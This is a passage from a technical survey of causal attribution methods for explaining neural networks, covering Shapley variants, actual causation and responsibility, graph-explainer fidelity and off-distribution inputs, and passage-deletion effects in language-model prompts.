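Squaring the errors can by itself produce the missing half, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the remaining copy making up for the deleted one. Suppose each copy adds 1 to a perfect forecast. Deleting one copy gives a squared error of 1, and deleting both gives a squared error of 4. The two separate deletions then account for only 2 of the 4, although neither copy made up for the other. For two parts with correlation r, the share is 1/(1 + r), which is very close to the published figures for r = 0.98 and r = 0.20. Leave-one-out does give correlated parts too little credit under this score, but the test is weak evidence that the network used one copy as a backup for the other.

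The credit TempShap assigns depends on how one divides the input. When Zhao and colleagues treated each feature's whole history as one part and calculated the Shapley values exactly, the pair received 347% of its joint value. The reference also mattered. When average values replaced the deleted parts, deleting in TempShap's order hurt the forecast faster than deleting in leave-one-out's order in 26 of 27 runs. When values predicted from the remaining parts replaced them, it did so in only 11 of 27.

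### The smallest contribution

A part can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once all the other parts are present. To discard such parts, *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average of a part's contributions over all orders with the smallest contribution. In its example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome, with fresh noise at each step. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, while the smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1. The smallest contributions are a better guide for choosing what to measure, because X₃ makes the other two unnecessary.

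This works if a part that adds nothing to some set of parts also adds nothing to any larger set, a condition called null monotonicity. A part's minimum is then zero exactly when the part is redundant given all the others. AND violates the condition when the reference is 0. Either input adds nothing to the empty set, so its minimum is zero, but deleting it from the full input changes the output.

Zheng and Raskutti mostly apply MinShap to data, refitting a model for each set of features. They offer a proof that null monotonicity holds in this setting if the outcome influences no feature and no effects cancel exactly. The proof overlooks a case. Suppose rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, and rain increases umbrella sales. Knowing only whether the sprinkler was on doesn't help predict umbrella sales. But once we know that the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain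 more likely, so adding wet grass as a feature makes the sprinkler useful. The method still gives the right answer if rain is also a feature, because the sprinkler is then useless again, but it can fail if nobody recorded the rain.

In simulations with 20 features, MinShap selected more consistent sets of features than leave-one-out with refitting. The overlap between sets from different runs was 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap and 0.67 to 0.74 for leave-one-out. MinShap used 50 orders of the features, which required fitting about 1,000 models, compared with 21 for leave-one-out. Repeating leave-one-out on random halves of the data made it about as accurate as MinShap in three of the four simulations, but then it took longer.

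A minimum is a poor guide to what one can delete from a fixed network. If A and B were exact duplicates, both would score zero and C would score 0.01. Discarding every part that scores zero would leave only C, and the prediction would fall to 0.32.

### Changing other parts first

Someone who wants to know whether A helped to cause the label "mutagenic" may not care about averages or minimums. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, define what it means for one event to have actually caused another. They start from the but-for test and allow other things to change first. In simplified form, a part is an actual cause of a prediction if:

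- The part is present and the network makes the prediction.
- Under some change to the other variables, removing the part changes the prediction and keeping it preserves the prediction.
- No smaller piece of the part would do.

If we first delete B from the invented molecule, the label stays "mutagenic" but changes when we also delete A, so A is an actual cause. B is also an actual cause, by the same argument. C is not, because the label doesn't depend on it, whichever nitro groups we delete.

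The full definition has a stricter second condition, which separates a duplicate from a backup. Suppose that Suzy's rock hits the bottle first. Billy's throw is then not a cause, even though whether the bottle broke would depend on it if Suzy had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl also require that the outcome still occur when we reset any variables on the path from cause to outcome to their actual values. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, and if we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws. This test requires a variable for whether each rock hits, which in a network means looking at the hidden neurons. Halpern and Pearl accept that verdicts depend on which variables a model includes, and regard this as an advantage because it shows people what they are really arguing about.

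Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes-or-no verdict into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause. Something that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. Each voter in a 6–5 victory has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 victory, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. When all inputs are on, each input's responsibility is 1/2 in OR, 1 in AND and 1/2 in a majority of three. Responsibility distinguishes duplicates from partners, which Shapley values don't, and it identifies the inputs of the majority function as causes, which inserting or deleting a single input fails to do.

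Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, so they are not shares of the outcome. The eleven voters' responsibilities add up to almost 2, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability. Responsibility also doesn't measure the size of an effect, because the outcome either happens or doesn't. In the invented molecule, A and B each have a responsibility of 1/2 for the label, and C has 0. But if we define the outcome as a probability of at least 0.955, removing any one part prevents it, so all three have a responsibility of 1, although C contributes almost nothing.

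The amount of computation depends on k. For one bond in a molecule with twenty, there are 19 ways to delete one other bond first, 171 ways to delete two and 969 ways to delete three. Showing that a bond has no responsibility requires trying all 524,288 combinations of keeping or deleting the other 19.

### Responsibility in images

An image has far too many pixels for such a search. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReX, a program that approximates it. ReX divides the image into four parts and runs the network with every combination of them masked. It scores the parts, subdivides those with high scores, and repeats the process with different divisions, by default 20 times. It then adds pixels to a masked image, starting with the highest scores, until the network gives the original label. These pixels form a small set that is sufficient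 for the prediction. Chockler and colleagues report that ReX was the most efficient black-box tool in their tests and gave the smallest explanations.

As *You Only Explain Once* (2023) describes it, ReX's responsibility score differs from Chockler and Halpern's. A part that suffices by itself gets 1, and if the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each of them gets 1/5. An input of OR therefore gets 1 and an input of AND gets 1/2, the reverse of the original definition. Both measures are reasonable, but a part scores high in ReX when it needs little help from other parts to produce the label, and high under the original definition when the label is already close to depending on it.

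Recent work applies ReX to medical scans. *3D ReX* (2025), which extends it to three-dimensional brain images, reports an earlier finding that ReX's explanations of tumour scans agreed well with outlines drawn by people when the masking value was zero. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that ReX can find several separate sufficient sets in one image, but its datasets contained no such cases. Redundancy between separate regions may therefore be uncommon in some kinds of image. According to the same paper, the number of runs grows at worst in proportion to the number of pixels, which is much slower than exponential growth but still means many runs for a large scan.

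### Necessity and sufficiency

Wang and colleagues' explainer searches for sufficient subgraphs, and other explainers search for necessary ones. Pearl defined three probabilities that cover both sufficiency and necessity. They are easiest to see in Hernán and Robins's family of twenty, where heart transplants would save six people and kill six others.

| Quantity | Meaning for the transplant | Value |
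|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | Among those who had it and lived, the share who would have died without it | 6/10 |
| Probability of sufficiency | Among those who went without and died, the share who would have lived with it | 6/10 |
| Probability of necessity and sufficiency | Among everyone, the share who would live with it and die without it | 6/20 |

(The first two values assume that chance decides who gets the transplant.) A trial can't reveal any of these, because nobody has both outcomes. It shows only that half the family would survive either way. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, therefore use a lower bound:

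P(necessary and sufficient) ≥ P(outcome with the treatment) + P(no outcome without it) − 1

For the transplant, the bound is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, well below the true value of 0.30. The bound would be exact if the transplant never killed anyone who would have lived without it.

Their method, NSEG, looks for the edges of a graph that make this bound as large as possible. The treatment is to keep only those edges, and "without it" means keeping some other set of edges. Substituting the network's probability for the target class gives

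bound = f(chosen edges) − average of f over other sets of edges

with negative values counted as zero. This is an individual causal effect with an average as its control.

The result depends heavily on the choice of other sets. Cai and colleagues call it reasonable to treat all of them as equally likely. Taken literally, this would make necessity irrelevant. The outputs of all the sets have a fixed total, so the set with the highest output also leaves the lowest average for the others, and is always chosen. NSEG does something more sensible in practice, adding random noise to the weights of the edges outside the explanation. Without the noise, the bound for A alone in the invented molecule is zero, since B and C do slightly better than A. For A and B together it is 0.95 − 0.32 = 0.63, and for the whole molecule it is 0.66. NSEG also penalizes large explanations, which can lead it to choose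 A and B, the best answer here. But it returns a set without showing that either member alone would have been enough.

NSEG avoids trying every set by giving each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusting the weights by following gradients. Cai and colleagues then measured how often the label changed when they removed the explanation, and how often it stayed the same when they kept only the explanation. The table gives the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which is high only if both are high. CF² is an earlier explainer that balances necessity and sufficiency with a weight chosen in advance.

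| Dataset | PGExplainer | CF² | NSEG, necessity only | NSEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 40.4 | 43.7 | 69.9 | 86.9 |
| Tree-Cycles | 23.5 | 43.0 | 64.8 | 39.3 |
| Tree-Grid | 60.2 | 48.8 | 62.2 | 99.6 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 96.0 | 97.9 | 32.6 | 98.6 |
| MSRC_21 (scenes) | 13.6 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 78.8 |

NSEG does well overall, but it barely beats CF² on the molecules, and on the scenes GNNExplainer scored 92.6. On Tree-Cycles, NSEG scored a perfect 100 with fractional weights, but these represent partial edges, which no real graph contains. When Cai and colleagues rounded each weight so that an edge was either kept or dropped, the score fell to 39.3.

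Cai and colleagues chose not to score NSEG against the usual ground-truth explanations for the molecules, citing chemical data in which only 76% of compounds with nitro groups on aromatic rings and 53% of those with amino groups were mutagenic. These data are another reason to be careful about CIExplainer's low score on MUTAG.

### Sets that settle the output

Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, score whole coalitions of features by how much closer they bring us to certainty about the output:

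score of a coalition = 1 − log P(y | do(coalition)) / log P(y)

P(y) is the probability of the observed output when nothing is fixed. P(y | do(coalition)) is the probability of that output when the coalition is fixed at its actual values and the other features vary as they usually do. A score of 1 means the coalition guarantees the output, and a negative score means the coalition makes the output less likely.

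Oesterle and colleagues give the example of an AND function in which X₁ is 1 in 10% of cases and X₂ is 1 in 80%, so the output is 1 in 8% of cases. When both inputs are 1, the coalition of X₁ alone scores 1 − log(0.8)/log(0.08) ≈ 0.9, X₂ alone scores about 0.1, and the pair scores 1. The rarer input gets more credit. They intend this, because a rare event is usually a more interesting explanation than a common one. The score therefore depends on the population as well as on the network and the input.

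ICECREAM tries all coalitions of one feature, then all coalitions of two, and so on, stopping at the first size where at least one coalition scores high enough. It returns every qualifying coalition of that size. For the label of the invented molecule, with all eight combinations equally common, it would return A and B as two separate explanations. That is more informative than screening's choice of A and C when the nitro groups were exact duplicates. But ICECREAM can miss larger alternatives. If either A alone or B and C together would guarantee a label, it returns only A.

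The researchers applied ICECREAM to a random forest that rates loan applications using 21 features. According to ICECREAM, age group, housing and job status determined one applicant's high-risk rating. SHAP's top three were the purpose of the loan, housing and personal status. The rating hardly changed when the researchers randomised the 18 features outside ICECREAM's coalition, whereas with SHAP's ranking they could randomise only 16 and keep it stable. Averaged over many applicants, the two methods did about equally well, but ICECREAM also shows how many features are enough to determine the rating, which a ranking doesn't.

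ICECREAM did much better at tracing failures in a simulated computer system with ten services. When a failure came from more than two simultaneous errors, it still identified them almost perfectly, while the accuracy of the other methods dropped sharply. In that test, it was also given the dependencies between the services. The main difficulty is the number of coalitions. With 21 features, there are 7,546 coalitions of up to four, and estimating the score of each takes many runs. The score also works only for discrete outputs, such as labels.

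### The case for the simple effect

The measures give different values for the three small functions. Each number below is for one input when all inputs are 1, with 0 as the reference. For ICECREAM, each input is 1 half the time.

| Measure | OR | AND | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion effect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Insertion effect | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Smallest contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
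| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility as in ReX | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ICECREAM, one input alone | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

No row gives the true importance of an input, because each row measures something different. The deletion effect is the easiest to state. It is the change in the output when one part is removed and everything else stays. For a molecule with twenty bonds, 21 runs of the network give the exact deletion effect of every bond. Exact Shapley values take 1,048,576 runs, and sampling reduces the number of runs but adds error. A Shapley value is also harder to explain to a chemist, since no single experiment on the molecule would produce a change of 0.323.

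The choice of reference input is also a problem for the more complicated measures. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example with f = X₁ + X₂, where each feature is either 1 or 2. Suppose X₁ is 2 in 90% of cases and X₂ is 2 in 10%. With the average as the reference, the Shapley values for the input (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.9, although the function treats the features identically. They reasonably defend this result by arguing that the value further from its average does more to make the output unusual. With a fixed reference of (1, 1), both features would get 1. Measures that remove many parts at once also run the network on stranger inputs. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX to compare image classifiers, acknowledges that virtually every masked image ReX creates is unlike the training data.

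This defence fails if someone reads a deletion effect of zero as proof that the network ignores a part. The same measure can fix this, because the definition of the individual causal effect also allows several parts to be deleted together. Deleting every pair of bonds in the same molecule takes another 190 runs. In the invented molecule, this would show that deleting A and B together has an effect of 0.64, while deleting either alone has an effect of only 0.10. That is more useful to a chemist trying to change the prediction than a score of 0.323 for each. Deleting pairs would still miss redundancy among larger groups, as in the function that needs any five of nine inputs. For those groups, sampling many orders is probably worth the computation.

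## Treated inputs unlike the training data

An off-distribution input is unlike the examples in a network's training data. Measuring an individual causal effect often creates such inputs, because cutting a graph down to a few edges breaks regularities that hold in every training graph. Carbon normally forms four bonds, counting a double bond as two, so a fragment that keeps only one of them breaks this rule. Fragments are also much smaller than the training graphs. The two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group make a graph with two edges, while the average molecule in MUTAG has about 20. In a social network, deleting most of the edges leaves nearly everyone with at most one friend.

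The network is trained on whole graphs, so training does little to constrain its outputs on fragments. A part's insertion effect can therefore be small even if the network relies on that part in whole graphs, or large even if the part hardly matters there. Deletion effects have the same problem when the deleted part is large, because the remainder is also a fragment.

*Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classified graphs by which of three patterns (a house, a cycle or a crane) was attached to a tree-shaped base. The network correctly classified one graph as "house", but when it was given the house alone, the probability of "house" was only 0.21, lower than the one-in-three chance of a random guess. A different subgraph, with less information about the class, scored 0.70. An explainer that ranked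 subgraphs by insertion effect would therefore have ranked this less informative subgraph above the house.

Across the dataset, the average score for the correct class also fell, from 0.958 on full graphs to 0.438 on the pattern alone. Wu and colleagues found that the network classified many different fragments as "cycle".

### Completing the subgraph

Wu and colleagues propose judging a subgraph by the network's output on realistic graphs that contain it. They derive this from a causal diagram with four variables: the full graph G, the subgraph S, the prediction Y, and an unobserved "distribution shift" D. G and D determine S, while S and D determine Y. This makes D a confounder, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. The patients' prospects were a confounder when the doctor with perfect foresight chose their surgery.

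Since D can't be measured, Wu and colleagues turn to Pearl's front-door adjustment. This method can estimate an effect despite an unobserved confounder if the treatment acts entirely through an intermediate variable that the confounder does not directly influence. The standard example is smoking, which might cause cancer through tar in the lungs, while an unobserved gene influences both smoking and cancer. Here the intermediate variable is a completion S*, a full graph that contains S and looks like the training data. The formula is:

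P(Y | do(S)) = Σ over S* of P(S* | S) × [Σ over S′ of P(Y | S*, S′) × P(S′)]

The inner sum averages the prediction for one completion over the subgraphs S′ that an explainer might have picked. The outer sum averages over completions, giving more weight to those more likely given S.

A generator supplies the completions. Its encoder represents each node as a list of random numbers whose averages and spreads depend on the full graph and the subgraph. Its decoder turns the numbers for each pair of nodes into the probability of an edge between them. Training rewards the generator for restoring missing edges, for giving similar representations to graphs of the same class, and for producing graphs that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. To score a subgraph, Wu and colleagues sample completions, run the network being explained on each and combine the outputs.

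In one film review that the network classified as negative, the subgraph contained the word "weak" and the link between "n't" and "funny". This subgraph scored 0.385 by itself and 0.913 over 50 completions.

### How well the completions work

Wu and colleagues used both methods to rank six explainers, then compared each ranking with a reference. For the synthetic graphs and handwritten digits converted into graphs, the reference was how much of each explanation belonged to the known pattern or digit. For the film reviews, it was the choices of 70 volunteers.

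| Dataset | Rank correlation with the reference, subgraph alone | Rank correlation with the reference, completions |
|---|---|---|
| Trees with a pattern | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Handwritten digits | −0.14 | 0.94 |
| Film reviews | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The scores behind the apparently large improvement on the first two datasets are less impressive. On the digits, the six explainers scored between 10.8% and 12.3% with completions, while guessing among the ten digits would give 10%. The nearly perfect ranking is therefore based on differences of at most 1.5 percentage points between scores close to chance.

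Completions also recovered only part of what the network lost on fragments. They raised the score for the correct pattern from 0.438 to 0.603, about a third of the way back to 0.958, and the score for the digits from 0.408 to 0.552, a quarter of the way back to 0.982. An individual explanation's score remained a poor guide to its quality. With GNNExplainer on the digits, the correlation between score and overlap with the digit rose only from −0.11 to 0.17.

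### Whether the shift is a confounder

The causal diagram doesn't fit the experiment. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues explain that D combines the training data, the network's parameters and the explainer. For one trained network and one explainer, all of these are fixed, and a constant can't confound anything. Even if D varied, the experimenter chooses the subgraph and feeds it to the network, which is an intervention that cuts the arrow from D to S. The two runs therefore show the effect of the bare house on this network's output.

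D could be a real confounder in a different study, one that collected subgraphs and predictions from hundreds of networks, each with its own explainer. A network's parameters would influence both which subgraph its explainer picked and how the network responded to it. But someone who can run the network doesn't need to infer an effect from such records.

The front-door formula also becomes simpler for a fixed network. Once the network receives the completion S*, its output is f(S*), whichever subgraph S′ the completion came from. The inner sum is therefore just f(S*), and the formula becomes:

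score of S = Σ over S* of P(S* | S) × f(S*)

This is an ordinary average over completions. FIDO, an earlier method for images, uses the same average, and the two formulas agree for a fixed network. Wu and colleagues argue that FIDO is biased because it omits the inner sum, which may be true under their diagram.

I think the distribution shift is a sign that the effect doesn't measure what people wanted to know. We can compute the network's output for a bare house exactly, and it is 0.21. But someone who asks why the network classified a whole graph as "house" wants to know the house's role among the tree's branches, and the output for a bare house is weak evidence about that.

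Averaging over realistic completions changes the question again, and it brings back the problem that Janzing and colleagues found with conditional averages. In the invented molecule, the carbon bond C hardly affects the prediction. Suppose that 90% of the training molecules with C also have both nitro groups, and the rest have neither. A perfect generator would add both nitro groups to C nine times out of ten, so C would score 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.32 ≈ 0.90, compared with 0.32 on its own. C would look like strong evidence, even though the added nitro groups caused the increase.

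A real generator adds its own biases. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was trained on limited data and produced some ungrammatical sentences. They also acknowledge that it can only add edges between nodes already in the subgraph, so it can't attach a missing tree to a bare house. The encoder, as they define it, takes the full graph as input along with the subgraph, so it could put back evidence that the explainer left out, and a poor explanation would then score well.

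A simpler experiment on the synthetic graphs, without fragments or generators, would be to keep the tree and replace the house with a cycle. Both inputs would then resemble training graphs, and the difference in output would be an individual causal effect with a realistic control. The replacement is harder in molecules, because whatever replaces a nitro group has to fit the bonds around it.

### Footprints on the sand

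RC-Explainer builds an explanation by adding one edge at a time, and throughout its training it runs the explained network on subgraphs. Wang and colleagues list this as a potential limitation because off-distribution subgraphs could make the estimated effect "unfaithful and unreliable".

Wang and colleagues show two failures from the photographs. In a surfing scene, RC-Explainer first chose "surfboard on water", which was nearly enough to recover the prediction. When it had to return 20% of the relations instead of 10%, it also chose "footprint on sand". Footprints often accompany surfing, but this relation shares no object with the first, so the subgraph had two disconnected parts. The explanation for a street scene, which began with "light on road", failed similarly. They offer such cases as a possible reason for the drop in accuracy between 10% and 20%.

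That is plausible but unproven. With about four relations instead of two, the larger explanation is closer in size to a real scene, so size alone can't explain the drop. Disconnected pieces might explain it, which could be tested by comparing connected and disconnected subgraphs of the same size. Footprints may also count against "surfing" in this network even in whole scenes, in which case the drop reflects how the network actually behaves.

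### Removing less at a time

Most tests of explainers also run the network on fragments of the input. The two usual scores, Fid+ and Fid−, measure fidelity. Fid+ is how much the prediction falls after removing the explanation, so higher is better. Fid− is how much it falls after removing everything else, so lower is better.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, keep the altered graphs closer to the originals by removing only a random sample of edges. Their version of Fid+ removes each edge of the explanation with probability 0.1, and their version of Fid− does the same to the edges outside the explanation. They average each score over 50 samples.

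To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues damaged known explanations by different amounts and checked whether more damage led to a worse score. A rank correlation of −1 between damage and Fid+ would be perfect. The robust version reached −0.99 or −1.00 in seven of eight combinations of network and dataset, while the correlation for ordinary Fid+ in those seven ranged from −1.00 to 0.23. In the eighth, the correlation was +1.00 for both versions, so both ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this type of network generalised poorly on that task. They also admit that robust fidelity, like the ordinary kind, gives a perfect score to an explanation that consists of the whole graph.

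Removing less keeps the inputs closer to familiar ones, but it also makes the robust score understate the effect of parts that duplicate each other. Suppose the explanation of the invented molecule is A and B, with each nitro group treated as a single edge. Neither is removed in 81% of samples, one is removed in 18%, and both are removed in 1%. The prediction falls by an average of 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.64 ≈ 0.02, although deleting both lowers it by 0.64. The average is this small because the score mostly measures the effects of single deletions, which also understate the effect of duplicates.

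*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) samples more widely, testing sufficiency on random subgraphs that lie between the explanation and the full graph, and necessity on subgraphs that lack the explanation. If all subgraphs of the invented molecule are equally likely, nitro group A is perfectly sufficient, because all four subgraphs that contain it get the label "mutagenic". Its necessity is only 50%, because two of the four subgraphs without A contain B and keep the label. A single deletion would miss this redundancy. The method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because some of the sampled graphs are still small fragments.

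*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) summarises OAR, a score computed by leaving the explanation in place and randomly changing the rest of the graph. If the explanation is good, the prediction should stay stable. OAR also reweights the altered graphs to keep the evaluation close to the original data distribution.

### Training the network on fragments

Another approach is to train the network on inputs with parts removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. ROAR, a method for images, removes the pixels that an explainer ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how much accuracy falls. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) adapts this to graphs by fine-tuning the existing network, which means training it a little further, separately for each share of edges removed.

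Their control experiment shows that a drop in accuracy can be misleading. They removed the uninformative edges first from synthetic graphs with known explanations. Accuracy still fell with the original network, but not after they fine-tuned it.

Amara and colleagues then tested published explainers and found that several were no better than choosing edges at random. These included Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, PGExplainer and Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records the change in output, much as a deletion effect does. But redundancy is a problem for this test too. If the top-ranked edges have duplicates, the fine-tuned network can use those instead, and its accuracy hardly changes. On MUTAG, the network still reached 85% accuracy with a random half of the edges removed.

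ROAR also suffers from information leakage, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed region. If an explainer always cuts out a cat-shaped patch, the network can recognize the cat from the shape of the hole. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by fine-tuning a network once on inputs with random parts removed, regardless of the explainer's output. The evaluation then never removes more of an input than was removed during fine-tuning.

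They tested this by adding increasing amounts of noise to explanations and checking whether each score reflected the damage. The table gives the rank correlations when the most important parts are removed first, where −1 is again perfect.

| Images and explainer | Ordinary fidelity | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
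| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity did at least as well as the other scores in every row, and in the second row it was the only one that ranked the explanations in the right direction. On film reviews, ordinary fidelity ranked the explanations perfectly, so how severe the problem is depends a lot on the data.

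Training with random removal may not suit every kind of graph. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) trains a separate evaluator network for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and things. It points out that explanations on these graphs usually cluster around a few entities, while dropping edges uniformly thins the whole graph.

All these methods score a network other than the original. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2025) examines the many explainers that search for important edges by giving edges fractional weights, although the network learned from graphs where every edge had a weight of 1. In one graph, lowering the weights to 0.9 for edges in the pattern and 0.3 for all other edges changed a correct prediction. The paper's method, STORE, trains a substitute network on both ordinary and reweighted graphs, and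 then explains the substitute.

STORE brought explanations closer to the known answers in 23 of 25 combinations of explainer and dataset, although every gain was smaller than one standard deviation of the original explainer's scores across ten runs. PGExplainer's score on MUTAG rose from 0.53, barely above chance, to 0.77.

The substitute's explanations may not apply to the original network. Chen, Ni and colleagues prove that the two networks share an explanation if both are nearly as accurate as possible, each graph has a unique explanation, and explanations are stable. Stability means that if a larger graph contains the explanation of a smaller one, both have the same explanation. The invented molecule violates stability. A graph with only nitro group A is explained by A, and one with only B is explained by B. The full molecule contains both groups, so stability would require its explanation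 to be A alone and also B alone.

Their own results raise a second doubt. On MUTAG, the original network stayed accurate when the supposedly explanatory edges had low weights and the background had high ones. They suggest that the network may rely on spurious background structure. If so, a substitute that relies on the nitro groups fits the chemistry better, but its explanations are wrong about the original network.

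### Proxy graphs and noise

*Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) returns to completing the subgraph, without changing the network. Its method, ProxyExplainer, reconstructs the explanation with one generator, produces a varied version of the rest of the graph with another, and joins the two into a "proxy graph". It looks for explanations whose proxy graphs keep the original label.

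The ProxyExplainer paper criticises an earlier method, MixupExplainer, which attaches the explanation to the leftover part of a different graph. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which is often false in real data. The criticism is fair if the aim is realism, but breaking the link between an explanation and its usual surroundings is useful for finding out what the network responds to, because it keeps the effect of the surroundings from being attributed to the explanation. ProxyExplainer instead trains its proxies to resemble the original graph, so evidence that the explainer missed may survive in the part meant only as filler.

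*NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the problem comes from how explainers suppress edges. Applying the usual masking to explanations known to be correct still moved the network's internal representation of the graph far from the original, so better explanations alone would not solve the problem.

They trace the shift to the size of the messages between nodes. Masking multiplies a message by a number between 0 and 1, and a weight of 0.5 cuts its squared length to a quarter. If that message supplies at least 10% of the total squared length in every layer, the total shrinks by at least 7.5% per layer, or about 21% over three layers. Luo and colleagues replace masking with noise:

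new message = √ρ × old message + √(1 − ρ) × noise

Here ρ is the share of the original message to keep, and the noise has the same length as the message but a random direction. The cross terms cancel on average, so the expected squared length stays the same, because ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1. Across eight benchmarks, NICE improved on the best competing method by an average of 8.67% in recall and 7.57% in AUC, two measures of agreement with the known explanations.

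In a network that adds up messages, their total size carries information about how many neighbours a node has, so deleting an edge should change it. Luo and colleagues call the shrinking size a confounding factor, but it is part of the effect of masking. Noise is a different reference input, suited to measuring what a message's content contributes when its size stays the same. Noise messages point in random directions, so they are also unlikely to resemble anything from training.

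The length of the vector a network uses to represent a graph may indicate how unfamiliar the graph is, which would help in judging whether to trust the output. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) replaced growing shares of each graph's edges with random ones, keeping the numbers of nodes and edges constant. As more edges were replaced, both the vector's length and the network's accuracy fell. Length is harder to interpret for explanatory subgraphs, because a smaller graph's vector can also be shorter just from having fewer messages contribute to it. Comparing a subgraph with random subgraphs of the same size would partly correct for this.

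## Removing passages from a language model's prompt

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text it starts from is the prompt, which often includes documents retrieved by a search system. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. We can test whether an answer depends on a particular document or reasoning step by comparing runs with and without it, as we did for bonds in a molecule, but we have to redefine the outcome, the control and the individual effect.

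### The outcome and the control

One way to turn an answer into a number is to fix the answer that the model originally gave and measure how probable it is under each prompt. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is tiny for long answers, so researchers use logarithms:

effect of passage s = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without s)

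This is a deletion effect, which this literature calls leave-one-out. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies it to records of what AI agents did, and averages the log-probabilities over tokens so that effects aren't larger just because the output is long.

The calculation is exact because the model doesn't have to generate a new answer, but it covers only one wording of the original answer. If deleting a passage makes the model generate "the bridge dates from 1931" instead of "the bridge opened in 1931", the log-probability of the original answer falls even though the content is the same. Other researchers let the model generate a new answer and check whether it is correct, or sample many answers and count how often the original one recurs.

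The usual control is the same prompt with the passage deleted. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this goes wrong: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence also changes the meaning of the third, because "he" now refers to John. A researcher could instead replace the passage with a placeholder, an irrelevant passage, or the same passage with one fact changed. Changing a fact measures the effect of stating that fact rather than another, whereas deletion measures the effect of stating it rather than omitting it.

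### Random answers

Programs often pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Always picking the most probable token, known as greedy decoding, avoids this. Without greedy decoding, researchers have to compare many answers from each prompt. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) does this and reports the size of the shift and a p-value. The p-value is useful because random answers, unlike a fixed network's outputs, have sampling error.

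Comparing many answers gives the average effect of removing a passage. Measuring an individual effect requires keeping the background factors u the same in both runs. For a language model, these are the random numbers used to pick the tokens. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each possible token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. This gives every token exactly the probability the model assigned to it. Running the altered prompt with the same random numbers shows what that particular run would have produced with that prompt. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) extends this method to existing text by inferring random numbers that could have produced it.

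The result depends partly on the sampling method. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 when a passage is present and 0.4 when it is absent, and otherwise answers "no". With shared Gumbel numbers, deleting the passage changes 20% of the answers, all from "yes" to "no". But a different sampler with the same probabilities could give the opposite answer every time the passage is deleted. *Counterfactual Token Generation* relies on a stability condition, under which the original token stays unless some other token has become more likely relative to it. This convention is sensible, but the model's probabilities alone don't imply it.

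### Two documents that state the same fact

In an invented example, a user asks when a bridge opened. The prompt contains a newspaper article and a county history, which both give the year as 1931, and a leaflet about tolls. The table shows the probability of the answer "1931" for two models, only one of which learned the date in training.

| Documents in the prompt | Date not learned in training | Date learned in training |
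|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| without the article | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| without the history | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| without the leaflet | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| without the article and the history | 0.02 | 0.90 |

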